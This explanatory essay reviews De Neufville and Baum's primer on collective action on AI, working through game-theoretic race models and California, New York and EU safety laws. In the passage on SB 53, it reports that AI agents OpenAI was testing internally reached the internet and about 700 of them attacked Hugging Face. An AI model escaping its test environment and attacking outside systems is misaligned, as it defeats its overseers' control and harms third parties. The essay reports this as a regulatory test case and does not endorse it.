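# De Neufville and Baum's 2021 review of collective action on artificial intelligence

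## What the review set out to do and how it classifies collective action

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum's *Collective action on artificial intelligence: A primer and review*, published in *Technology in Society* in August 2021, is about cooperation in the development of AI. It starts from the premise that how AI turns out depends on the actions of many people and organisations whose interests only partly agree. The primer explains the concepts that social scientists use to study cooperation. The review covers earlier writing on cooperation on AI, with particular attention to AI races, in which developers or states compete to reach a capability first, and to three kinds of remedy: government regulation, private markets and community self-organizing.

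Both authors worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank that studies extreme global risks. Baum, who co-founded and directs the institute, trained in engineering and holds a doctorate in geography. De Neufville, who led the work on the article, was the institute's director of communications until the end of 2021. He is a political scientist by training, according to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), which fits the remark in GCRI's August 2021 newsletter that the primer's concepts come mainly from political science.

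By 2021 a good deal had been written on AI and collective action, but De Neufville and Baum found it scattered and "generally poorly grounded in the broader social science study of collective action". They also observed that most of it dealt with avoiding catastrophe from advanced AI. They wrote the review to give readers from different fields a common starting point, and the institute lists social scientists, computer scientists, policy analysts and government officials among those readers. The poor grounding matters in practice because someone who knows only one model of failed cooperation will tend to see it everywhere and prescribe the same solution each time, even when the parties only need to talk to each other.

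This account of De Neufville and Baum's position rests on three short texts: the article's abstract, GCRI's announcement (*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*), and the summary of the same title that de Neufville (2021) wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The worked numbers and most of the AI examples come from other literature or from arithmetic.

De Neufville and Baum define collective action as action by two or more agents whose efforts combine to produce a result. This covers a research team writing a paper, and it would also cover two companies fixing a price, since the result need not be good for anyone else. De Neufville and Baum hold that collective action is needed to make AI more capable as well as safer. The term "collective action problem" is narrower and refers to a situation in which agents who each pursue their own interest may reach a result worse for the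 group than one they could have reached together.

De Neufville and Baum identify three needs for collective action on AI: people have to agree on rules and standards, develop AI that is broadly beneficial rather than merely profitable or otherwise useful to whoever built it, and avoid competition or conflict that could lead someone to build or use AI unsafely. These needs are probably not equally hard to meet. Rival firms can all gain from a shared technical standard, but a firm that holds back for safety may fall behind a competitor. De Neufville and Baum distinguish such cases by how closely individual interests match those of the group, what kind of good is at stake, and how many actors the result depends on.

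### Whether interests converge or diverge

GCRI's primary distinction is between situations in which each party does best for itself by doing what is best for the group and situations in which it does not. The standard illustration of the second kind is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, each gets a token sentence on a lesser charge.

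Whatever Cinque does, Tanya does better by confessing. If he stays silent, confessing lets her walk free, and if he confesses, it spares her the long sentence. Cinque can reason in the same way, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. A promise to stay silent would not help them, since each would have the same reason to break it.

The argument needs only that each player ranks the four outcomes in the given order, whether for selfish reasons or not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. Well-meaning AI developers can therefore face the dilemma too, for example when two laboratories each sincerely believe the world is safer if they reach some capability before their rival. Repetition softens the dilemma because players who expect to meet again can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds, which Tanya and Cinque cannot do.

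In a coordination problem, by contrast, interests mostly align and the difficulty is settling on the same choice. The review's example is the development of common AI platforms. Suppose two firms must each build on platform A or platform B. If both choose A, each gains 3. If both choose B, each gains 2. If they choose differently, their products do not work together and each gains 0. Once the firms match on either platform, neither gains by switching alone, so the match holds without enforcement. They can still fail, though in a milder way. They may guess wrongly and mismatch, or they may both choose B and stay there because a firm that moves to A alone drops from 2 to 0. A firm that cannot ask its rival has a higher expected gain from A if it puts the chance of the rival choosing A above 40%, where the two options are worth the same (0.4 × 3 = 0.6 × 2).

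Something close to this has since happened among competing AI companies. In December 2025 the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) started under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, with contributions from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI and the payments company Block. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI agents to connect to outside tools and data. According to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation to be new home for MCP*, products from rival companies, including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, had already adopted it. By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations. They joined without any law requiring it, as the theory predicts when interests converge. However, companies have not fully settled on a standard. That same month Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol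 proliferation problem*, described companies trying to make sense of MCP alongside other agent protocols, A2A and ARD.

Game theorists also study an intermediate case, the assurance game, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other will and to defect if the other will not. Two laboratories that could each spend six more months testing a model are in an assurance game if each would happily do so provided the other did too. They are in a prisoner's dilemma if each would prefer to skip the tests while the other performs them. An outsider watching both laboratories rush could not tell which game they were playing. The distinction matters because reliable information about what the other is doing may be enough to solve an assurance game, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the incentive to defect.

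### What kind of good is at stake

De Neufville and Baum also sort situations by two properties of the goods involved. A good is excludable if people can be kept from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less of it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry contrasts a streetlight, which shines on the neighbours whether or not they helped pay for it, with a grain of rice, which only one person can eat. Economists have a name for each of the four combinations of these properties.

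| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: time on a cluster of AI chips | Club good: a closed AI model, available to subscribers |
| **Non-excludable** | Common resource: the hours that volunteers on open-source software have for reading AI-written bug reports | Public good: published research on making AI safe |

The entries for chips and safety research follow *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues. The paper classes computing power, research funding and specialised talent as both rivalrous and excludable, and finds that the knowledge produced by safety research often behaves as a public good. The other two entries are only illustrations, and neither fits its category perfectly. For example, a closed model is non-rivalrous in that one customer's use does not wear it out, but every query takes up chip time,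 which is rivalrous.

Non-excludable goods are hard to fund because people can enjoy them without paying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a numerical example, which also fits two laboratories that would both benefit from a new safety test. Suppose the test is worth 100 to each and costs 150 to develop. It is worth developing because its combined value to them is 200. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays alone, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so the test never gets made. The kind of good at stake helps to determine whether interests diverge, so the review's distinctions overlap.

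De Neufville and Baum hold that individual and group interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous. They reason that the supplier can limit an excludable good to those who have contributed to it in some way, so nobody can benefit without contributing, and that users have no reason to fight over shares of a non-rivalrous good because it does not run out. One can add that each new paying member makes the good cheaper for the rest. A private good, such as chip time, is also excludable, but it is rivalrous because an hour one laboratory uses on the cluster is unavailable to others.

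Even when alignment is easy, the outcome for AI safety can be bad. Suppose a company develops a method that prevents a dangerous kind of failure and sells it only to subscribers. The company recovers its costs and the subscribers get the method, but a laboratory that doesn't subscribe keeps running its systems without it. If those systems fail, the harm may reach everyone, including subscribers. Turning safety knowledge into a club good helps pay for it but keeps it from some of the people whose use of it matters most. Blomquist and colleagues add that much safety work depends on advanced capabilities or produces them as a by-product, so a state or company may keep a safety advance private because sharing it would also strengthen a rival.

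The categories are also less fixed than they look in the table. Radio broadcasts were once a public good because anyone with a receiver could tune in, but digital technology has made it possible to exclude people who do not pay. Law can have the same effect, as when a patent makes an idea excludable for a time. In AI, the developer often decides how excludable a model is. A company that sells access to a model has a club good, but it gives up most of its power to exclude if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). Governments can also make AI more excludable. Blomquist and colleagues note that moves in the United States in January 2025 to restrict international transfers of AI technology created a new means of exclusion.

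### How many actors the result depends on

The primer's remaining distinction is whether the outcome depends mainly on a single actor or on contributions from many. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* explains the three standard cases in the economics of public goods with the example of a city that needs walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on everyone's combined labour, the case is one of summed effort. If each person builds a stretch of wall and attackers come over at the lowest point, it is weakest-link. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is best-shot. Dependence on a single actor can therefore mean either that one actor's success is enough, as in best-shot cases, or that one actor's failure is enough to defeat the whole effort, as in weakest-link cases.

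Blomquist and colleagues find summed-effort, best-shot and weakest-link problems in AI safety. Developing shared standards for safety assessment depends on summed effort, so it needs broad participation. A breakthrough in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified, would be a best-shot good, since one group could find it and everyone could use it. Basic precautions are a weakest-link problem because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone, as a disease outbreak can. Blomquist and colleagues also borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, an actor with enough resources and enough to gain that it will supply a public good whatever others do. A leading AI state might be such an actor and pay for safety work itself.

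Varian then asks how much effort people will make if they each consider only their own costs and benefits. Each agent in his model receives a value v if the system works, and each unit of effort costs them c. The probability P that the system works rises with effort, but each additional unit raises it by less. When P depends on the agents' total effort, an agent stops adding effort once v times the increase in P from another unit would be less than c. The agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work while the others free ride. If the agents are identical, total effort stays the same however many of them there are, even though the amount that is worthwhile for the group grows with each additional beneficiary. Only one agent contributes in the best-shot case, too.

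In the weakest-link case, by contrast, you gain nothing by building higher than your neighbour, or by letting your own stretch fall below his, as long as the extra height is worth its cost to you. Suppose that each laboratory in the previous safety-test example must now complete its own half of the test, at a cost of 75, and that half a test is worthless. If both do their part, each still comes out 25 ahead. If only one does, it loses 75 and the other gets 0 instead of 100. Neither can free ride, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game with two stable results: both laboratories contribute, or neither does. Varian finds the same pattern more generally, with a range of stable outcomes from zero effort upward. He regards the highest as the likely one because every agent prefers it.

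Laboratory experiments support the broad prediction. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be least common in weakest-link games and most common in best-shot games, and their results strongly confirmed this. However, their subjects moved in sequence, which probably matters a good deal for AI. In Varian's model, only the best outcome remains when the second player can observe the first player's effort. AI companies that cannot see how carefully their rivals test do not have this advantage.

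In Varian's analysis of weakest-link cases, when agents differ, the one with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of reliability for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include an agent for which care is very costly, so reliability tends to fall as the group grows, whereas it tends to rise when agents' efforts are summed.

Suppose that five laboratories each run an independent 2% risk of causing a disaster over some period. The probability that all five avoid disaster is 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, which leaves a 9.6% chance of at least one disaster. If one laboratory cuts corners until its own risk is 20%, the probability that all five avoid disaster falls to 0.98⁴ × 0.80, or about 0.738, and the chance of at least one disaster rises to 26.2%. The other four can do little to offset this by being more careful, because even if they reduced their own risks to zero, the chance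 would still be 20%.

The example is not a pure weakest-link case, since every laboratory's risk adds to the total. It also depends heavily on the laboratories' failures being independent. If all five relied on the same flawed method, their failures would tend to happen together. In the extreme case, where either all of them fail or none does, five laboratories with a 2% risk each would give a 2% chance of disaster, but all five would fail at once. Competition could also break the assumption, in a way that raises the risk. If the careless laboratory's speed pushed the other four to cut the same corners, so that all five ran a 20% risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 67%.

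## When AI races are dangerous

In De Neufville and Baum's account, an AI race might bring useful AI sooner, but it becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in moving quickly conflicts with everyone's interest in safe and beneficial AI. Two firms racing to finish a medical tool, for example, may get it to patients a year early, but they may also skip tests.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, calculate where that boundary might lie. Teams in their model race through many rounds of development and either always follow safety precautions or never do. Skipping precautions makes a team faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Suppose most of the reward lies in the final prize and unsafe teams move twice as fast. If the risk of disaster is below 50%, the teams as a group do better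 by racing, because the time saved more than makes up for the prizes lost. If it is above about 83%, they settle on precautions without outside pressure. Between those figures, they would all do better with precautions, but they imitate whichever team is doing best, and most end up skipping them.

The model gives the absurd-sounding result that a race is acceptable at a 49% risk of disaster because a disaster in it hurts only the team that caused it. If bystanders suffered too, the range in which speed is good for everyone would shrink, probably by a lot.

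### Near-term and long-term races

De Neufville and Baum distinguish near-term AI races from long-term ones. The near-term races are corporate and military competition, and the earlier writing they found on these dealt mainly with military applications. The long-term races are to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would greatly outperform them.

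Long-term races are more dangerous because the developers may be unable to control what they build. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race in which every party placed enormous value on reaching superintelligence first would probably leave less time for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It would also draw resources away from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on that research.

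De Neufville and Baum add that near-term races could affect the long-term development of AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes one way this might happen. If chips, data or skilled researchers become scarce, the first company to succeed can secure them before its rivals, so a lead in today's products could become a lead towards AGI. Distrust may also carry over, because companies that have seen each other cut corners on a chatbot have little reason to expect restraint when the stakes are higher.

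However, the link is not automatic. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article from *Foreign Affairs*, describes separate contests over frontier models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in robots and factories, and notes that a lead in one does not necessarily bring a lead in the others. The near-term race also matters in its own right. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) introduces expert papers on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid race itself.

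### A race between two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast laboratory beats a careful one 80% of the time. A careful winner causes a disaster 2% of the time and a fast winner 20% of the time. If there is a disaster, neither laboratory gets the prize and each loses 50, whichever of them caused it.

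If both are careful, each can expect 49 from the prize (0.5 × 0.98 × 100), minus 1 for the risk of disaster (0.02 × 50), which leaves 48. If both are fast, each can expect 40 from the prize (0.5 × 0.80 × 100), minus 10 for the risk of disaster (0.20 × 50), which leaves 30.

When a fast laboratory meets a careful one, the chance of disaster is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 16.4%, so each loses 8.2 on average. The fast laboratory's expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.80 × 100 − 8.2 = 55.8, and the careful one's is 0.2 × 0.98 × 100 − 8.2 = 11.4. The table also gives the results if each laboratory loses 150 in a disaster, which triples every deduction.

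| | Disaster costs each 50 | Disaster costs each 150 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both careful** | 48 each | 46 each |
| **One fast, one careful** | 55.8 for the fast, 11.4 for the careful | 39.4 for the fast, −5 for the careful |
| **Both fast** | 30 each | 10 each |

At a cost of 50, the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by going fast, whether its rival is careful (55.8 versus 48) or fast (30 versus 11.4). Trust does not help, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 7.8 by going fast. A penalty for going fast would make mutual care stable if it were above 7.8, and would make care the better choice even against a fast rival if it were above 18.6.

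At a cost of 150, the laboratories are in an assurance game. Each now does best to be careful if the other is careful (46 against 39.4), but still does best to race if the other races (10 against −5), so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If a laboratory puts the chance that its rival will be careful at p, being careful has an expected payoff of 46p − 5(1 − p) and racing has one of 39.4p + 10(1 − p). Being careful is better once p exceeds about 69%. A laboratory that puts the chance at 60% will therefore race, even though it would much prefer that neither did.

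The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when each laboratory would lose about 104 in a disaster. The loss must exceed about 567 before being careful is a laboratory's best choice whatever its rival does. These figures count only the laboratories' own losses. A disaster could do far more harm to the public, and the laboratories would still face a prisoner's dilemma if they expected to bear little of that harm.

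### Two early accounts of racing and restraint

The formal study of AI races goes back at least to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

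Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing to a rival. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1 in n if there are n teams. Teams therefore choose the safety level at which the gain and loss balance, s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams or more enmity make the race more dangerous. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams take every precaution, whereas five teams choose a safety level of 0.4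 and face a 60% chance of disaster.

More surprisingly, information also raises the danger. With the same values and two teams, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team needs only enough speed that the runner-up wouldn't benefit from undercutting it, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e. A team with a large lead can therefore be careful, but one that is only 0.3 ahead, with e at 1, runs a 70% risk.

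There are exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if capabilities are private and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With the importance of skill (µ) at 8 and enmity (e) at 1, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 1.6% for five.

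In July 2019 Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, asked what would make AI companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. They named five factors:

- **High trust:** a company is confident that others will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** it expects a lot from mutual cooperation.
- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it cooperates and others do not.
- **Low advantage:** it gains little by exploiting others' cooperation.
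- **Shared downside:** it expects mutual defection to turn out badly.

The factors come from the same comparison of expected values that produced the 69% threshold for the two laboratories. That example also shows how they can work against each other. Raising the loss in a disaster from 50 to 150 reduced the advantage of racing against a careful rival and made mutual racing worse, both of which favour restraint. But it also increased exposure, since the payoff to a careful laboratory with a fast rival fell from 11.4 to −5. A company that becomes more afraid of a disaster may therefore want an agreement more, but also be more afraid of being the only one to keep it.

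Askell and colleagues noted that companies that cooperate on safety can still compete in everything else, and that some failures to cooperate are good for the public, as when a price war lowers prices. They also acknowledged that a real company might defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the consequences of neglecting safety, which better incentives would do little to prevent.

### RAND's model of a race between states

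*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, an American research organisation, applied similar reasoning to states. In its model, two countries choose at the same time, and only once, between baseline development and an accelerated path that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI; it receives A and the other receives B. If they choose the same path, each has an even chance of developing it, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the shared risk, even if the baseline country develops AGI.

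A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what the study calls a coordination game and this report calls an assurance game. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 and an assurance game if c is 40. Despite its title, the study leaves open which of these the real race is. That depends on how the countries weigh the benefits of being first against the risks.

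In a second version of the model, the countries choose repeatedly, AGI may arrive in any round, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the interim earnings then count for more. Suppose each country must pick one path and stick to it, with the same numbers as before and a cost of 10. If there is a 90% chance in each round that AGI does not arrive, mutual restraint is stable as long as a country earns at least 1.6 more per round from it than from racing alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference has to be at least 14. The model implies that agreements get harder to sustain as AGI seems closer, which is also when they would matter most.

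If the countries can instead respond to each other's past conduct, and AGI is far enough off, they can sustain mutual restraint whenever holding back together gives each a better result per round than racing. Each can then deter the other by threatening to accelerate permanently. The threat works only if a country can tell that its rival has accelerated, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

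Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country causes the whole cost c. A rival that also accelerates therefore adds no danger and improves its own chance of winning, so racing is always the best reply to racing, however great the risk. This makes the model more pessimistic than it has to be. In the two-laboratory example, a second fast laboratory does add to the risk, so when the risk is high enough, care is the best choice whatever the other laboratory does. Abraham and colleagues list their assumption among those that future work could change.

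### Objections to the race models

Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described the American race with China as having "no clear prize or finish line", and pointed out that victories in the nuclear and space races had not lasted long or meant much. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a related point, contrasting China's several races with an American obsession with AGI.

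A race without a finish line can still be dangerous. Askell and colleagues noted that companies in a perpetual race have reason to hurry as long as being ahead brings at least a moderate advantage and no leader is yet entrenched. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) have since modelled such a race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

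If the risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is intermediate, pacing and all-out racing are both stable, and two firms that start tied at the safety threshold would prefer to pace. If the risk is high, all-out racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. As the loss from a disaster rose past 104 and then 567, the two laboratories went through much the same sequence, so the finish line seems to matter less than the critics suppose.

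Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models before release, because a firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. This complicates Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other, so news of a close rival can only make them less careful. When firms can respond, they can use the same news to check whether a rival has kept to the agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh's model looks closer to the behavior of AI companies, which constantly revise their plans, but secrecy might still be safer in a final sprint too short for firms to react.

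Another objection is that first movers may gain little. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the upside of racing may be overestimated and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If they are right, the RAND model's result is more hopeful. In the earlier example, raising B from 20 to 80 cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 24 to 6. With a cost of 10, this turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

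But a small first-mover advantage makes the world safer only if the competitors know it is small, because governments and companies act on what they believe the prize to be. When President Trump launched an AI plan in July 2025, he said that America was "going to win" the race. Han and colleagues warn that belief in a race can lead developers to cut corners whether or not the race is real.

The remaining dispute is whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that it is, because states value relative capability over absolute safety. On its account, they do so because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a future one. The paper measures a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always ends up less secure. The formula guarantees this result because it has no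 term for a disaster. It describes governments that ignore the risk of disaster, as some may, but it cannot show that a government that took the risk seriously would still want to race.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that might motivate the United States to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that on those assumptions a race would heighten the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They therefore consider the race an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Root (2026) reaches a partly similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. His first model of the American and Chinese race is a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and repeated play makes the rivalry worse,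 but adding existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

I think the case for the assurance game is stronger when both sides believe a disaster is likely and would be severe, but it is less reassuring than it may seem.

Each of the two laboratories needed to be about 69% sure that the other would slow down before it would do so itself. Rival states may find it hard to be that confident without some way to check on each other.

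*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a case that the symmetrical models also leave out, in which one state starts ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause. If they fear it less than they fear losing, and are close to level, both race. In some conditions they are in an assurance game, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and worries less about losing control. In that last case, the laggard would race even if it knew that the leader had paused. Stopping it would require making racing less attractive or convincing it that a catastrophe would be worse than it thinks.

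## Government regulation and private markets as solutions

De Neufville and Baum find three main kinds of solution in the literature on collective action: government regulation, private markets and community self-organizing. They conclude that each can help with AI but none is likely to solve every problem, so a mix of solutions that work in different ways and at different scales may do better than any one alone. De Neufville adds that any such mix must take into account how open developers are about their technology.

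The review's conclusion is cautious, but it fits the variety of problems. Firms that choose a common platform need no penalties. A hospital can refuse to pay for a diagnostic tool that misreads scans. But if two laboratories both gain by skipping a test, and a failure would mostly harm people outside them, someone has to make skipping it less profitable. Usually only a government can do that for both laboratories at once.

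### How a rule changes the incentive to race

In the earlier two-laboratory example, where each laboratory loses 50 in a disaster, a laboratory gains 7.8 by going fast if its rival is careful and 18.6 if its rival is fast. To remove that gain, a regulator has to define carelessness, detect it, and impose a penalty larger than the gain.

The penalty has to be much larger because inspectors miss some violations. If they catch one careless laboratory in four, the fine must exceed 31.2 to make mutual care stable and 74.4 to make care the better choice against a fast rival. Catching half would halve both figures. A regulator can therefore make up for weak inspection with heavier fines, but it cannot take more than the laboratory owns.

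If each laboratory would lose 150 in a disaster, the rule does not have to achieve as much. An expected penalty of 5 lowers the confidence each laboratory needs in its rival from about 69% to 46%, and inspections can provide some of that confidence even without a fine.

All this assumes that the rule binds both laboratories. The table shows what happens in the earlier case, where a disaster causes a loss of 50, if going fast carries an expected penalty of 20.

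| Who the rule binds | Result | Payoffs | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | Both fast | 30 each | 20% |
| **One** | Bound laboratory careful, rival fast | 11.4 and 55.8 | 16.4% |
| **Both** | Both careful | 48 each | 2% |

A rule that binds only one side does little for safety and cuts the bound laboratory's payoff by more than half, which gives it a strong reason to leave. Askell and colleagues warned that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so national rules might lead governments to compete for them instead of making development more responsible. They also cited research that found competition between regulators sometimes raised standards.

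Regulation is also limited by poor information and slow rule-making. Askell and colleagues noted that even people who understand an AI system's technical details may be unable to measure its risks, so a regulator may be too strict or too lenient. Rule-making can be too slow for systems that act faster than people can respond, as trading algorithms do in a flash crash.

Still, drug companies also profit from being first, and they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure have together made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Drug regulators can demand clinical trials before a drug is sold, however, while nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent for frontier AI.

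### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for what the framework must contain. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

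Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it breaks its own framework, so the law turns some of a company's promises into duties. This also gives companies a reason to make few or vague promises. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, called the relevant language in its framework ambiguous.

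A harder test came that summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A state official told lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, because the reporting rules cover only a limited set of incidents outside evaluations. The public learned of it from OpenAI and from outside investigators, whose investigation OpenAI limited to 18 days of events. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

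So the law failed at detection, before the size of the fine could matter. The Attorney General has since opened an investigation, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In December 2026 the Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill to set what CBS News calls "speed limits" on AI development (*California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

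Defenders of SB 53 judge it by a different aim. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe it as a way to gather evidence for later policy by having companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These are fair reasons to leave the safety standard open, but they are less persuasive as a defense of the law's checks, because SB 53 does not require independent audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required them every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

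New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). These developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours.

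A new state office will oversee the reports. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). In November the state's Attorney General announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

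Both states keep incident reports out of public records, although California will publish summaries from 2027, as CalMatters (2025) reported. Secrecy may make companies more candid with the state, but it does little to reassure their rivals.

The European Union's AI Act includes a set of duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. National authorities are the main enforcers of these duties. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

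Another set of rules applies to developers of general-purpose models and is more relevant to AI races. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

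If the prize of 100 in the two-laboratory example is worth $10 billion, a laboratory gains $780 million by racing against a careful rival. California's maximum fine would offset that gain only if the state proved 780 violations. The EU could fine a company with $10 billion in turnover $300 million, which is still too little to offset it. But the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost the company far more than the fine.

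These laws treat the competitors they cover fairly equally. Illinois has passed a similar law, and the three states' definitions and requirements are nearly identical, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so a company gains little by moving from one of these states to another. The main difference is that Illinois requires independent audits. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it is based.

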